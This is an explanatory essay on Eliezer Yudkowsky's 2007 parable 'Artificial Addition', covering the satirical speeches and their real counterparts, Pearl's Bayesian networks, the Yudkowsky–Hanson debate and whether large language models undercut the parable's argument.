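# "Artificial Addition": Yudkowsky's parable of building calculators without understanding arithmetic

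## What happens in the parable, and whom does it mock?

*Artificial Addition* is a short parable about artificial intelligence (AI) that the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 20 November 2007. In it, people can add numbers but do not know how they do it, and engineers try to build adding machines by every method except finding out what addition is. Addition stands for intelligence. Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), meant the story as a satire on the AI research of his day and on the philosophers and futurists who judged it.

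### Publication

The essay first appeared on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about systematic errors in human thinking whose main contributors were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky was posting almost daily, with *Conjuring an Evolution to Serve You* the day before, *Truly Part of You* the day after, and *Leaky Generalizations* the day after that. In 2015 his institute collected several years of these posts in an electronic book, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. The parable is essay 147 there, in the part called "Fragile Purposes", according to one reader's summaries for the *Rationality Reading Group*. That part belongs to *The Machine in the Ghost*, the third of the collection's six books. The book version of *Artificial Addition* differs little from the post. It changes "Philosophers, of course" to "Some philosophers, of course" and drops a promise to continue the theme the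 next day.

Yudkowsky had told the story before, in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002). There, a hypothetical research team doesn't know how a computer's processor adds, so it tries to write down every sum one at a time. The processor holds each number as 32 bits (ones and zeroes), so a number can take 2^32 values. A complete list of sums for two numbers therefore needs 2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 entries, or about eighteen billion billion. Yudkowsky announced the draft online on 21 April 2002. It appeared in print five years later in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a multi-author collection (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007).

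In the chapter, but not in the blog post, Yudkowsky concedes that the analogy is somewhat unfair, for two reasons. First, even if the story is right about arithmetic, it does not prove that the same mistake caused the troubles of real AI. Second, a big list of sums would have visible regularities, so a Martian who read the program could infer the arithmetic behind it, whereas nobody could recover the meaning of the arbitrary labels in the AI programs Yudkowsky was criticising. By 2007 he was more confident, and wrote that the real history of AI supports the same lessons as the fiction.

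### The story

The people in the parable have evolved the ability to count sheep and add sheep. They cannot observe how they do it, just as Aristotle could see perfectly well and knew nothing of his visual cortex. They lack Peano arithmetic, the formal theory from the nineteenth century in which two rules settle every sum of whole numbers:

- a + 0 = a
- a + S(b) = S(a + b), where S(b) means "the number after b"

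The philosophers in the parable have got only as far as writing "Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen", which records a sum without showing how to work it out.

Pocket calculators in this world use a lookup table, a stored list of questions and answers, so they can return only what somebody entered. A team of experts types in the sums of numbers from zero to one hundred (a full table would have 10,201 entries). If a user asks for two hundred plus two hundred, the calculator shows an error message, although the answer, four hundred, is obvious to everyone.

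In the parable, many philosophers conclude that calculators only simulate addition, because a human has to count the thirteen sheep before typing "thirteen". *Computers Can't Do Math*, an essay in the magazine Plough, defends a similar position about real computers. Other philosophers in the parable think themselves too sophisticated for such intuitions. They hold that the label "thirty-seven" has meaning because it refers to thirty-seven sheep and stands in a network of relations to other numbers, so the label inside the machine needs no structure of its own.

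This second group resembles the defenders of the semantic network, a way of storing knowledge in which a programmer writes a label for each concept and draws links between the labels. Yudkowsky detested semantic networks, and in the 2002 draft he described their contents as "LISP tokens carved in mockery of real concepts" (LISP is the programming language that AI researchers traditionally used). A real computer does give thirty-seven an inner structure. It stores the number in binary, as 100101, and adds by working on those digits, so it can add two numbers that nobody has added before.

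Nobody in the story has built an "Artificial General Arithmetician", only narrow machines such as one for numbers between twenty and thirty. The name plays on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term then fairly new to print, which means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Goertzel and Pennachin wrote in their preface that they were naming a previously unnamed body of research, which they distinguished from "narrow AI" that can only play chess or diagnose diseases. They had heard serious estimates for the arrival of AGI that ranged from five or ten years to centuries. The parable's best experts lean toward the long end and think it will take at least a hundred years before a calculator can add as well as a twelve-year-old.

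Yudkowsky tells all this with a straight face, and some early readers took him at his word. One commenter, a software developer of ten years' standing, protested that calculators obviously can add 200 and 200 and that their processors do not use lookup tables. Another gave up at the twelve-year-old because Yudkowsky cited no evidence for the experts' estimate. A third searched the web for "artificial addition" and understood only halfway through the speeches that the subject was AI. Somebody eventually pointed the developer to the first word of the essay, which is "Suppose". (Computers that added by table have in fact existed. IBM's 1620, on sale from 1959, looked up the sums of single digits in its memory. But it also carried from one column to the next, so a small table served for long numbers, which is just the trick that the parable's engineers are missing.)

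### The twelve speeches

The satire centers on twelve consecutive speeches in which people answer one another about how to get machines to add, or why machines never will. When one speaker proposes storing more facts, another replies that experts could never type in enough of them. Someone who wants to scan a human brain is told that a neural network will do instead. A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units. The strengths of the connections between them are set by training on examples, not by a programmer.

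Yudkowsky names only three real things in the speeches: Moore's Law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), Gödel's theorem and the philosopher John Searle. The other counterparts in the table are inferences from what the speakers propose.

| What the speaker wants or argues | Builds or denies? | Real counterpart | What its holders claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
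| Store enough common-sense sums, and real addition will appear | Builds | Cyc, Douglas Lenat's hand-built store of everyday knowledge (inferred) | Machines learn slowly because they know so little, so people must enter common sense by hand until the machine can read and ask questions for itself. |
| Let the machine learn as children do, from sets of apples | Builds | Alan Turing's "child machine" of 1950 and later developmental robotics (inferred) | It is easier to build a simple mind that can learn, and then teach it, than to program an adult one. |
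| Let it understand language and read the Web | Builds | Machine reading, such as Oren Etzioni's KnowItAll (inferred) | Software can collect facts from web pages on a huge scale without people labelling examples for it. |
| We will probably never know what arithmetic is | Denies | Colin McGinn's "mysterianism" about consciousness (inferred) | The human mind may simply lack the concepts that an explanation would need. |
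| Evolve an adder, as Nature did | Builds | Evolutionary computing, such as Hugo de Garis's artificial brains (inferred) | Variation and selection can produce circuits too complex for any engineer to design. |
| Work from the bottom up and let arithmetic emerge | Builds | Rodney Brooks's behaviour-based robots (inferred) | Layers of simple behaviour, in direct contact with the world, add up to intelligent conduct without a central plan. |
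| Wait for computers as powerful as the brain | Builds | Hans Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts (inferred; Moore's Law named) | Weak hardware has held AI back, and one can estimate when hardware will match the brain. |
| Scan every neuron of a brain and simulate it | Builds | Whole brain emulation (inferred) | With a good enough scan and good models of single neurons, a computer could run a mind that nobody understands as a whole. |
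| Train a neural network and never know how it adds | Builds | Connectionism, the school of David Rumelhart and James McClelland (inferred) | Networks can learn from examples what nobody has managed to state as rules. |
| Gödel's theorem rules out formal systems, so the brain must add by quantum physics | Denies | Roger Penrose (inferred; Gödel named) | Mathematicians can see truths that a given set of formal rules cannot prove, so the mind does something no computer does, probably with the help of quantum effects. |
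| If arithmetic were simple enough to copy, we could not count high enough to build computers | Denies | A quip usually credited to the physicist Emerson Pugh (inferred) | If the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. |
| The "Chinese Calculator" has rules for adding but no real numbers in it | Denies | Searle's Chinese room (named) | A program responds only to the shapes of symbols, and that can never amount to understanding, however good the replies. |

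Cyc is the surest of the inferred matches. Yudkowsky had complained about the project in his 2002 draft, and when Hanson, who found Lenat's theory plausible, later asked him what was wrong with it, he replied with only a list of his own essays, starting with *Artificial Addition*. The match with de Garis is also fairly good, since Goertzel and Pennachin published a chapter by de Garis on evolved hardware in the same volume as Yudkowsky's chapter. Their own opening chapter has a section on emulating the human brain. Yudkowsky would have met both ideas there, if not long before.

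It is harder to tell whom the speech about emergence mocks. Its call for a bottom-up approach fits Brooks, but a year later Yudkowsky attributed almost the same slogan to people promoting neural networks, so he may have had connectionists in mind both times. The real dispute between the schools was less clear-cut than the parable's. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, refused to join either side. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, an essay from around 1990, he argued that AI has no unifying laws like those physics has for electromagnetism, and that builders should combine connectionist parts with symbolic ones, which work by explicit rules.

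Several of the speeches are caricatures, some broader than others. The believer in computing power predicts that machine arithmetic will arrive on 27 April 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning. Moravec and Kurzweil gave their forecasts in years and decades. Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the work of the human retina, then scaled the figure up to the whole brain. The parable's speaker has no such argument and wants more power only to hold a bigger lookup table. The neural network enthusiast declares that such networks are "just like the human brain". People did promote neural networks this way, and Yudkowsky had remarked in 2002 that the early ones could at most have been compared to an earthworm's brain, and that even this would have been wrong. But the founders of connectionism wanted to use certain properties of the brain, such as the way it combines many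 weak clues to reach an interpretation, rather than simply copy it.

The broadest joke is about Gödel. His theorem shows that any consistent set of formal rules that is rich enough for arithmetic, and that a computer could list, leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. It doesn't prevent a machine from adding two and two, and Penrose, whose argument was about mathematical insight, never thought it did. Yudkowsky's speaker applies that argument to sums a child can do, which makes it look absurd.

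Three of the proposals now read differently from the rest because large language models combine them. A large language model is a neural network trained first to predict text, usually from a very large internet collection, with enormous computing power. One speaker in the parable wants to read the Web, another wants bigger computers, and a third is content not to know how the network works. No such model existed in 2007, and Yudkowsky presents these proposals as rivals.

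Eight of the twelve speakers have a plan for building an adding machine, and Yudkowsky is no kinder to the four who don't. The most interesting of these four thinks arithmetic is unknowable. He starts from Yudkowsky's own complaint, that the others don't know what arithmetic is and are hiding this behind plans that sound like progress, but he infers that probably nobody will ever know. Yudkowsky has continued to argue against this inference. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares recall the scientists and philosophers who once believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life.

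The speaker who invokes quantum physics is a borderline case, since he might accept an adding machine that worked on quantum principles. Searle's follower grants, at least for argument's sake, a set of rules that gives the right answer to twenty-one plus sixteen, but denies that anything in the system is really adding. Better engineering could not satisfy him, though it would satisfy the user who typed in two hundred plus two hundred.

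### The two morals

Yudkowsky says he has told the parable with different morals at different times. In 2002 the lesson was that AI researchers had tried to build the upper levels of thought without the lower ones, as if one could have numbers without the bits beneath them. In 2007 he says it is dangerous to believe statements you could not work out again from your own knowledge, and dangerous to look for a way around a basic confusion instead of clearing it up. The calculators illustrate the first danger, because they play back their makers' sums like tape recorders and cannot produce a new one. The makers, and the onlookers who tell them to give up, illustrate the second, because none of the twelve speakers proposes to find out what a number is.

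## Why did Yudkowsky think understanding had to come first, and does the argument hold?

What the parable's engineers lack is short enough to write on a card, and it lets a real processor do without the table of 2^64 sums. The processor adds roughly as a child does on paper, column by column from the right, except that it works in binary. In every column it combines three bits: one from each number (a and b) and the carry from the column before (c). Two rules cover every case:

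- The sum bit is a XOR b XOR c, which is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1.
- The carry to the next column is 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1.

Three bits have only eight possible combinations, so eight rules, used 32 times, replace the whole table. Here are the rules applied to two sums from the parable, the second of which made the calculator show an error.

| | 21 + 16 | 200 + 200 |
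|---|---|---|
| Carries coming in | 100000 | 110010000 |
| First number | 010101 | 011001000 |
| Second number | 010000 | 011001000 |
| Sum | 100101 (37) | 110010000 (400) |

In the first sum, both numbers have a 1 in the sixteens column. That column gets a 0 and a 1 is carried to the thirty-twos, so the total is 32 + 4 + 1 = 37. The second sum needs three carries and comes to 256 + 128 + 16 = 400, so the same rules work past one hundred without being extended.

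The rules of addition work on the digits inside a number. The parable's labels have no internal parts, so entering more of them brings the experts no closer to a machine that adds. *Artificial Addition* mentions this lesson about "levels of organization" before its two main morals.

### Could you work it out again?

Yudkowsky's warning about borrowed statements applies to people as well as calculators. Someone who hears from a physicist that "Light is waves" can repeat it. In *Truly Part Of You*, the sequel to the parable, Yudkowsky asks whether this person would have expected anything different if the physicist had said that light is made of "little curvy things". They probably wouldn't, because they learned the word "waves" without the mathematics that physicists mean by it.

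Yudkowsky adapts a test from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who mocked programs in which somebody had typed that happiness is a state of mind. McDermott suggested renaming "state of mind" G1073 and seeing whether the program still seemed impressive. In Yudkowsky's version, people imagine losing a piece of their own knowledge and ask whether they could regenerate it. The parable's calculator fails this test because, if someone deletes "seven plus six equals thirteen", the sum stays lost until somebody types it in again. Yudkowsky thinks he could re-prove Pythagoras's theorem if he forgot every proof of it, but he is less sure that he would notice the theorem if he had forgotten that too.

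The test matters because circumstances change, and someone who knows the answers but not the method must go back to the source for new ones. A person who knows only that two plus four equals six can't work out two plus five. A shepherd's apprentice who drops a pebble in a bucket for each sheep that leaves the fold, but doesn't understand why, won't know what to do if he drops one too many.

This is plainly right for addition, but it is too strict as a general standard, because some knowledge has to come from outside and takes up space. A reader of the sequel gave a good counterexample. Nobody can derive the Spanish word for "desk" from anything else, and no algorithm for a dictionary is much shorter than the dictionary.

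### The blindfolded archer

Yudkowsky's other moral is that the builders mistake a gap in their own knowledge for a property of arithmetic. Those who call arithmetic emergent seem to disagree with those who call it unknowable, but both groups have stopped looking for an insight that a human could have and that they happen to lack. In his December 2008 essay *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he made the general point that ignorance of a phenomenon is a fact about somebody's state of mind, not about the phenomenon. He also blamed institutions. An academic who has to publish every month can't spend years on a problem with nothing to show for it, and investors want a builder to start now or do something else.

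People with such a gap usually can't see it. Most alchemists, Yudkowsky guessed, found their work difficult and never thought that they were missing atoms and molecules. In the same way, a plan to collect sums from the Web looks fine to its author, who would have to know what addition is to see what is wrong with it. Yudkowsky compares him to a blindfolded archer who shoots at a distant target and cries, "You can't prove to me that I won't hit the center!" The comparison contains an argument, which one can set out in three steps:

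1. Of all the machines that somebody could build, very few add.
2. A builder who does not know what addition is has no way to tell those few from the rest.
3. So the plan he picks will almost certainly fail, and it is no evidence in its favour that he sees no objection, since he would see none either way.

Yudkowsky concludes from this that "Until you know your idea will work, it won't." But his premises support only "it almost certainly won't", and even that depends on how many shots the archer gets. If one design in a million works, a thousand random tries have about a 0.1 percent chance of success, and a million tries have about a 63 percent chance. One commenter remarked that a random shot is still more likely to hit than no shot. Another called AI a William Tell target, where a near miss could be very unfortunate. That is a different reason from Yudkowsky's not to shoot blind, because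 it applies even if the shot might succeed.

### Pearl's burglar alarm

Yudkowsky's historical evidence concerns Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. The problem was how a program should draw a conclusion and later take it back, which deductive logic can't do. Darwiche, in *Modeling and Reasoning with Bayesian Networks*, gives the example of a program that has deduced that a bird flies and must keep that conclusion even if it learns that the bird has a broken wing. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic, meaning that a conclusion implied by some statements is still implied when others are added.

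Researchers therefore designed non-monotonic logics, with default rules that hold until something contradicts them. Yudkowsky says there were dozens, all awkward. His example is a burglar alarm. If it goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if the owner then hears of a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't.

Pearl (1987) pointed out that the logics did not distinguish default rules that run from cause to effect (fire usually comes with smoke) from those that run from effect to cause (smoke suggests fire). Without that distinction, a program can conclude that an earthquake suggests a burglar, because an earthquake suggests an alarm and an alarm suggests a burglar. Attaching numbers to the rules did not help by itself. *The Certainty Factor Model* (2016) traces the flaws of one such scheme to its treatment of uncertain rules as self-contained modules. That treatment works for logical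 rules, but how strongly an alarm suggests a burglar depends on what else the owner knows.

Pearl's answer was the Bayesian network, a kind of graphical model. The programmer draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and, for each item, writes down how probable it is given its direct causes. The laws of probability then settle what to believe after any piece of news. The alarm has become the standard illustration. *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, credits it to Pearl and puts the interest in earthquakes down to his living in Los Angeles. With the usual textbook numbers, the chance of a burglary is 0.001 and the chance of an earthquake, which is independent of it, is 0.002. Over a million nights this gives:

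| What happens | Nights | Chance of an alarm | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| Burglary only | 998 | 0.94 | 938.1 |
| Earthquake only | 1,998 | 0.29 | 579.4 |
| Neither | 997,002 | 0.001 | 997.0 |
| All nights | 1,000,000 | | 2,516.4 |

The owner who hears the alarm, and nothing else, should look at the share of alarms that come with a burglary:

P(burglary | alarm) = (1.9 + 938.1) / 2,516.4 ≈ 0.37

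If he then learns of an earthquake, only the two rows with an earthquake remain:

P(burglary | alarm, earthquake) = 1.9 / (1.9 + 579.4) ≈ 0.003

The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so the burglar is no longer needed to explain it. This is called "explaining away". The lecture slide *Explaining away* illustrates it with a house that jumps, either because a truck hit it or because of an earthquake. The two causes are independent, but once we know the house jumped, evidence for one is evidence against the other.

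With these numbers, an alarm does *not* mean that there was probably a burglar, because the largest group of alarms has neither a burglar nor an earthquake behind it. The intuition that the calculation was meant to capture, "alarm, so probably burglar", is therefore wrong here, and a logician who added an exception for earthquakes would be patching a bad rule. The network is also compact in the same way as the adder. Suppose two neighbours, John and Mary, may phone when they hear the alarm. A full table of probabilities for the five yes-or-no facts needs 31 numbers, while the network needs ten, because each neighbour's call depends only on the alarm.

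So the example is a good one, though the history was less tidy than Yudkowsky made it. Non-monotonic logics did not disappear. *Nonmonotonicity of Probabilistic Reasoning* defends them as useful for programming and for storing knowledge in an easily extended form, and treats probability as something to combine with them. Pearl himself kept working on default rules, and *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (Goldszmidt and Pearl, 1996) presents a system with properties of both logic and probability. Nor did Pearl find his insight by turning away from the awkward attempts, since his 1987 paper begins by surveying what they had got wrong.

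Even people who have the insight can disagree about how to apply it. One commenter on *Artificial Addition* described an assassin who poisons the king's coffee and a bodyguard who adds an antidote, which would have been fatal without the poison. The king lives. The commenter argued that the poison caused the king to survive, under a definition of cause that Pearl developed with Joseph Halpern. Others who also knew Pearl's methods replied that the commenter's model left out an arrow, since the bodyguard acted only because of the assassin.

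### Flying before understanding flight

The archer analogy supports the claim that builders who do not understand a problem will very probably fail. "It won't" makes the stronger claim that they cannot succeed. That claim is false, and only it would justify rejecting a plan merely because nobody can explain why it should work.

In 1783 the brothers Joseph-Michel and Jacques-Étienne Montgolfier flew balloons over a fire and thought the smoke lifted them. The balloons rose because hot air expands, so the air inside weighed less than the cool air the balloons displaced. Yudkowsky argued in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that someone who knows only that birds "magically fly" will find it hard to build a flying machine, and needs the concept of aerodynamic lift. But the Montgolfiers built one without that concept and with a wrong theory of why it flew.

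A defender of Yudkowsky can answer that the brothers had more to go on than a blindfolded archer. They had seen things rise over a fire, and they could hold a bag over one, watch what happened and try again. This is true, but the archer comparison leaves out such feedback. Even a blindfolded archer can correct his aim if he hears where each arrow lands. A builder needs less understanding beforehand when he can learn more from failed attempts.

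Natural selection produced brains without understanding anything, as Yudkowsky granted in the same 2008 essay. He wrote that building an AI without understanding intelligence is not necessarily impossible, since copying a brain neuron by neuron would eventually work, and so would evolving an AI, though evolution might take a computer the size of the Moon. He thus gave up the strong claim that understanding has to come first, but he still objected to hoping for success without being able to explain where it would come from. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted the essay for discussion, a reader answered that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that nobody understands and that outperform other methods. The reader thought Yudkowsky was entitled to his preferences but not to state them as certainties.

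### Hanson's mass of details

Addition and the burglar alarm each turned out to have a compact key, but two cases do not show that every problem has one. Robin Hanson pressed this objection for years. In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson (2008) accepted most of what Yudkowsky had said about Pearl and about generating knowledge from principles, and doubted that Lenat would dispute it either. But he defended Lenat's case for entering common sense by hand. Lenat, in *Computers versus Common Sense*, called computers without it idiot savants. He had learned from Eurisko, his self-improving program of the 1980s, that a clever design achieves little until it has a large stock of content to work with. Hanson summed up this lesson as "architecture is overrated". He thought Cyc's store "truly spectacular" in size and scope, and suggested judging the theory by whether other serious AI projects wanted to import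 what Cyc knows, as they should if knowing a lot matters that much.

A few days later, in a comment on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, he wrote that some systems "can just be a mass of details", which one has to master as details. In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. He argued that New York works very well though nobody understands at a deep level why. He thought no theory would ever let a planner design a vastly better city all at once, because making a city work is mostly a matter of getting many small things right.

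If minds are like that, Yudkowsky's advice could do harm. A researcher who stops building to look for the missing insight may spend years searching for something that does not exist, while others collect the details. Yudkowsky replied that we should first ask whether compact insights exist, and then, as a separate question, whether people can find them in reasonable time. That is a fair way to divide the problem, but his reply doesn't answer either question.

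He was blunter about Cyc itself, calling its contents "fake knowledge". He proposed McDermott's test, which replaces every English name in a program with a random label to see what the program can still do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play exactly as before, while Cyc might do little more than count to four and check a few simple axioms. He added that people can train a chimpanzee, whose brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, to hold up signs that read "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France.

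Hanson had good answers to both points. If somebody replaced every word that a person speaks or hears with a random label, that person couldn't hold a conversation either, so the test can't separate real knowledge from fake. And computers already do many things that chimpanzees cannot. Another weakness of the renaming test is that a large enough web of relations (this thing has slit pupils, chases mice and sits on mats) might fit only cats, whatever label the programmer used, just as a long enough coded message has only one sensible reading. An outsider who knows about cats could then decode the web, but that doesn't show that Cyc could do anything with it.

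Events favoured Yudkowsky on Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the long debate between the two men, scored the predictions that later evidence could test. (FOOM was their word for an AI that suddenly improves itself and leaves everyone else behind.) By then Cyc's makers reported 25 million axioms. They still had customers, who could check how the program reached its conclusions, but the leading AI systems did not use its database. Hanson had conceded by 2011 that Cyc might hold too little information, or hold it in the wrong form, but he did better than Yudkowsky on most other questions.

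| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Whom the review favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before emulated brains? | Yes | Probably not, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, on slight evidence |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one system help others? | Seldom | Often | Hanson |
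| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Hard to call |
| Will a few deep insights be enough? | Yes, about ten or even fewer | No, it takes thousands of small ones | Depends on the reading, leans to Hanson |

The review puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. The row on computing power is the most awkward for the parable, which makes fun of a man waiting for faster machines. During the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996. The review's counterexample is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. AlexNet succeeded less because of a new algorithm than because graphics chips let its makers train a much larger network than before.

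The scores depend on how precise the predictions were, and one later commenter thought that a forecast whose outcome people still dispute may have been closer to astrology. The row on human knowledge is an example. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go without seeing any human games and surpassed what players had worked out over centuries. Yudkowsky took this as a victory for design over content. Hanson replied that it was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow program could progress quickly without human content. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a video game with hidden information and far more complicated rules, did start from records of human play.

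## Did large language models prove the parable wrong?

Four of the parable's speeches together come close to a plan for building a large language model. Yudkowsky makes fun of all four, but AI companies later did roughly what the speakers proposed.

| Mocked proposal | What the companies did | What the speech leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Learn as children do, from sets of apples | Gave the machine examples and let it find the patterns | The examples were mostly text, not objects |
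| Read the Web | Collected a huge amount of text from the internet | The network learns by predicting text, not by filing away facts |
| Train a neural network and never know how it adds | Trained networks that nobody could fully explain | Researchers first had to find designs that kept improving with size |
| Wait for computers as powerful as the brain | Spent billions of dollars on computing | The power went into training, not into a bigger lookup table |

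None of the speakers describes the training, which does most of the work. The network reads some text and gives a probability p to each possible next word. Its error, or loss, is −ln p for the word that actually comes next. Suppose the text reads "twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven", and the network gives "thirty-seven" a probability of 0.1. The loss is then −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30, whereas at a probability of 0.9 it would be only 0.11. A procedure called gradient descent works out how the loss responds to a small change in each connection, and adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

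new strength = old strength − η × (change in loss per unit change in strength)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this over trillions of words. Companies then train the model further by rewarding good answers, a method called reinforcement learning. Nobody has to define addition for the network at either stage.

Large language models have done far more than the parable's experts expected. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) refuted a well-known conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve a certain logic problem, using a core algorithm that a Claude model found with no human input. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test made up of real freelance projects, the best AI did 2.5 percent of them at least as well as a human professional. Another Claude model has since reached 41.3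 percent, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026).

### Language is part of intelligence but not of arithmetic

In July 2023 a post called *The world where LLMs are possible* praised the parable as witty and said that it had "aged not so well". The post first reconstructs why the parable had seemed convincing. There were three good reasons to doubt that a machine could get to addition by reading:

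- Language is a roundabout way to express arithmetic, so a machine that works through language will be less accurate than one that works on numbers directly.
- A collection of true sums is not the rule behind them. To get from one to the other, the machine needs induction, the ability to infer a rule from cases, and somebody has to build that in too.
- Addition is simpler than language, so a builder who can't make an adder won't be able to make a reader.

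All this holds for addition. The post argues that it fails for intelligence, because language and induction are parts of intelligence and not parts of arithmetic. In order of complexity:

- arithmetic < language < intelligence
- arithmetic < induction < intelligence

Learning language makes more sense as a way to reach intelligence than as a way to reach addition, because language is harder than addition but is itself part of intelligence. It also helps that people have written down most of what they know, including how to reason well.

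The post is right about where the analogy fails, but the ordering doesn't explain why training on language produces so many abilities, since a machine could have one part of intelligence and lack the rest. The training task probably explains it. People write about everything, so a network predicts their next word better if it has learned some chemistry, law and arithmetic. As one commenter on Yudkowsky's record pointed out, the network behind GPT-4 (OpenAI's 2023 model) would not have acquired such a range of abilities if OpenAI had trained it only to play chess.

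According to the post, Yudkowsky had a reason for choosing addition. If intelligence has a simple core, perhaps something like Bayesian reasoning, from which language and everything else follow, then the analogy is exact. Hanson had doubted that such a core existed. The post treats language models as evidence against a simple core, though not proof. They may be weaker evidence than the post suggests, because gradient descent could have found a simple core without anyone knowing. The models do show that a builder can produce the abilities without knowing whether the core exists.

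At the time, the author could still find it ironic that language models were bad at calculation. That irony has since worn off.

### Moravec's date

In a comment on the parable, one reader quoted its speech about neural networks and said that it "sort of anti-predicts the deep learning boom, but only sort of". The commenter argued that simple networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, did not scale up well, so researchers had to find better structures and learned something about vision in the process. But the best systems by then came from making a general design enormous, with no new knowledge of games or language, and the commenter took some credit away from Yudkowsky as a forecaster for that reason. In 2026 another reader asked Yudkowsky to trace the source of his error, since nature had "smiled upon those who side stepped the problem".

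A third commenter wondered whether anybody had argued, decades ago, that AI was only waiting for computing power. Hans Moravec did in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He put the brain's work at about 10^13 operations per second, and expected supercomputers to reach that figure by about 2010 and cheap computers around 2030. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, made a similar forecast around 2009, and it influenced the company's plans.

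In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary conversation in which Moravec predicts strong AI for 2010 and a younger Yudkowsky explains the mistake. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power there is, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph for only the first of these. Critics replied that Moravec had never predicted 2010, and they found Yudkowsky's version either careless or dishonest. The relevant section of Moravec's book is headed "human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028.

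The later date makes more sense even on Moravec's own figures, because a computer that only matches the brain would need thirty years to give a network as much experience as a thirty-year-old has had. To do it in three months, the computer would have to be 120 times faster, which takes about seven doublings. At two years each, they move the date from 2010 to 2024. The calculation is rough, and real language models have needed much more computing than it allows, but it shows why nobody should have expected AGI as soon as the first computer matched the brain.

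Yudkowsky's point about the three unknowns is logically correct, and a forecast can come out well by luck. Still, with two years to go, Moravec's 2028 looks like a good guess, and Legg's similar method gave the mid-2020s. Both men were wrong about much else. Moravec overestimated progress in robotics and paid too little attention to training, while Legg expected neuroscience to supply the designs, and DeepMind later abandoned most of its neuroscience-inspired work. If both forecasts are about right despite such mistakes, their shared reliance on computing power probably explains most of their accuracy.

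### Bad reasons for a right answer

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has collected Yudkowsky's writing on neural networks from 2007 and 2008. Yudkowsky complained that outsiders always proposed them as the brilliant new idea, although people had been proposing them for three decades without achieving general intelligence. He called himself "no fan of neurons". He imagined somebody who builds a large, complicated network because the brain is large and complicated, and then waits for it to think: "And nothing happens. Why should it?" Turner asked whether someone who expected the deep learning revolution could plausibly have written this.

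It is hard to say that large language models proved the parable wrong. Yudkowsky's defenders say he was attacking bad arguments for neural networks, not the networks themselves, and they have some good evidence. In *Failure by Analogy* (2008), he wrote that these networks resemble biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. He was criticizing the inference that something that looks like a brain will think like one. He judges an argument by how shocked you could justifiably be if its conclusion turned out to be false. You could be very shocked to find Mercury in the orbit of Mars, because the theory that predicts its position has passed extremely precise tests, but you would have no right to be shocked if house prices fell after rising for twenty years.

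The essay applies the same test to a man who wants to buy a supercomputer that performs 10^17 operations per second because the brain performs that many. He cannot explain what computing power has to do with intelligence without mentioning brains. The Wright brothers, by contrast, could have explained how their wings worked to somebody who had never seen a bird.

Nor did Yudkowsky think that networks could not work at all. In 2008 he pointed out that a common kind of network unit can do exact Bayesian reasoning. The unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a total z, and its output is 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose a hypothesis starts at odds of 1 to 9, and two otherwise unrelated clues each favour it by 3 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 9 to 9, an even chance. The unit reaches the same answer by adding logarithms:

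z = ln(1/9) + ln 3 + ln 3 = 0, and 1/(1 + e^0) = 0.5

Yudkowsky guessed that this was one reason such units often did well. He also wrote admiringly of a robot that ran on about twenty artificial neurons, because its builders knew what each neuron did. He thought the old symbolic AI would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon.

His defenders add that the networks of 2007 were very different from today's. Even the enthusiasts had little more to show than a win in a contest for reading handwritten digits, and the transformer, the design that modern language models use, came ten years later. This excuses getting the timing wrong, as nearly everyone did, but it is less of an excuse for misjudging which line of research would succeed, since the enthusiasts never claimed that their existing networks were intelligent.

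A cleverer defence is that gradient descent, rather than people, finds the algorithm, and that because it works without understanding, it needs enormous amounts of data and computing, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. But anyone who argues this concedes the critics' main point. The speaker in the parable says that you can train networks to do things "without knowing how they do them", and gradient descent is how you do it. After each attempt, it uses the error to work out which way to adjust the network.

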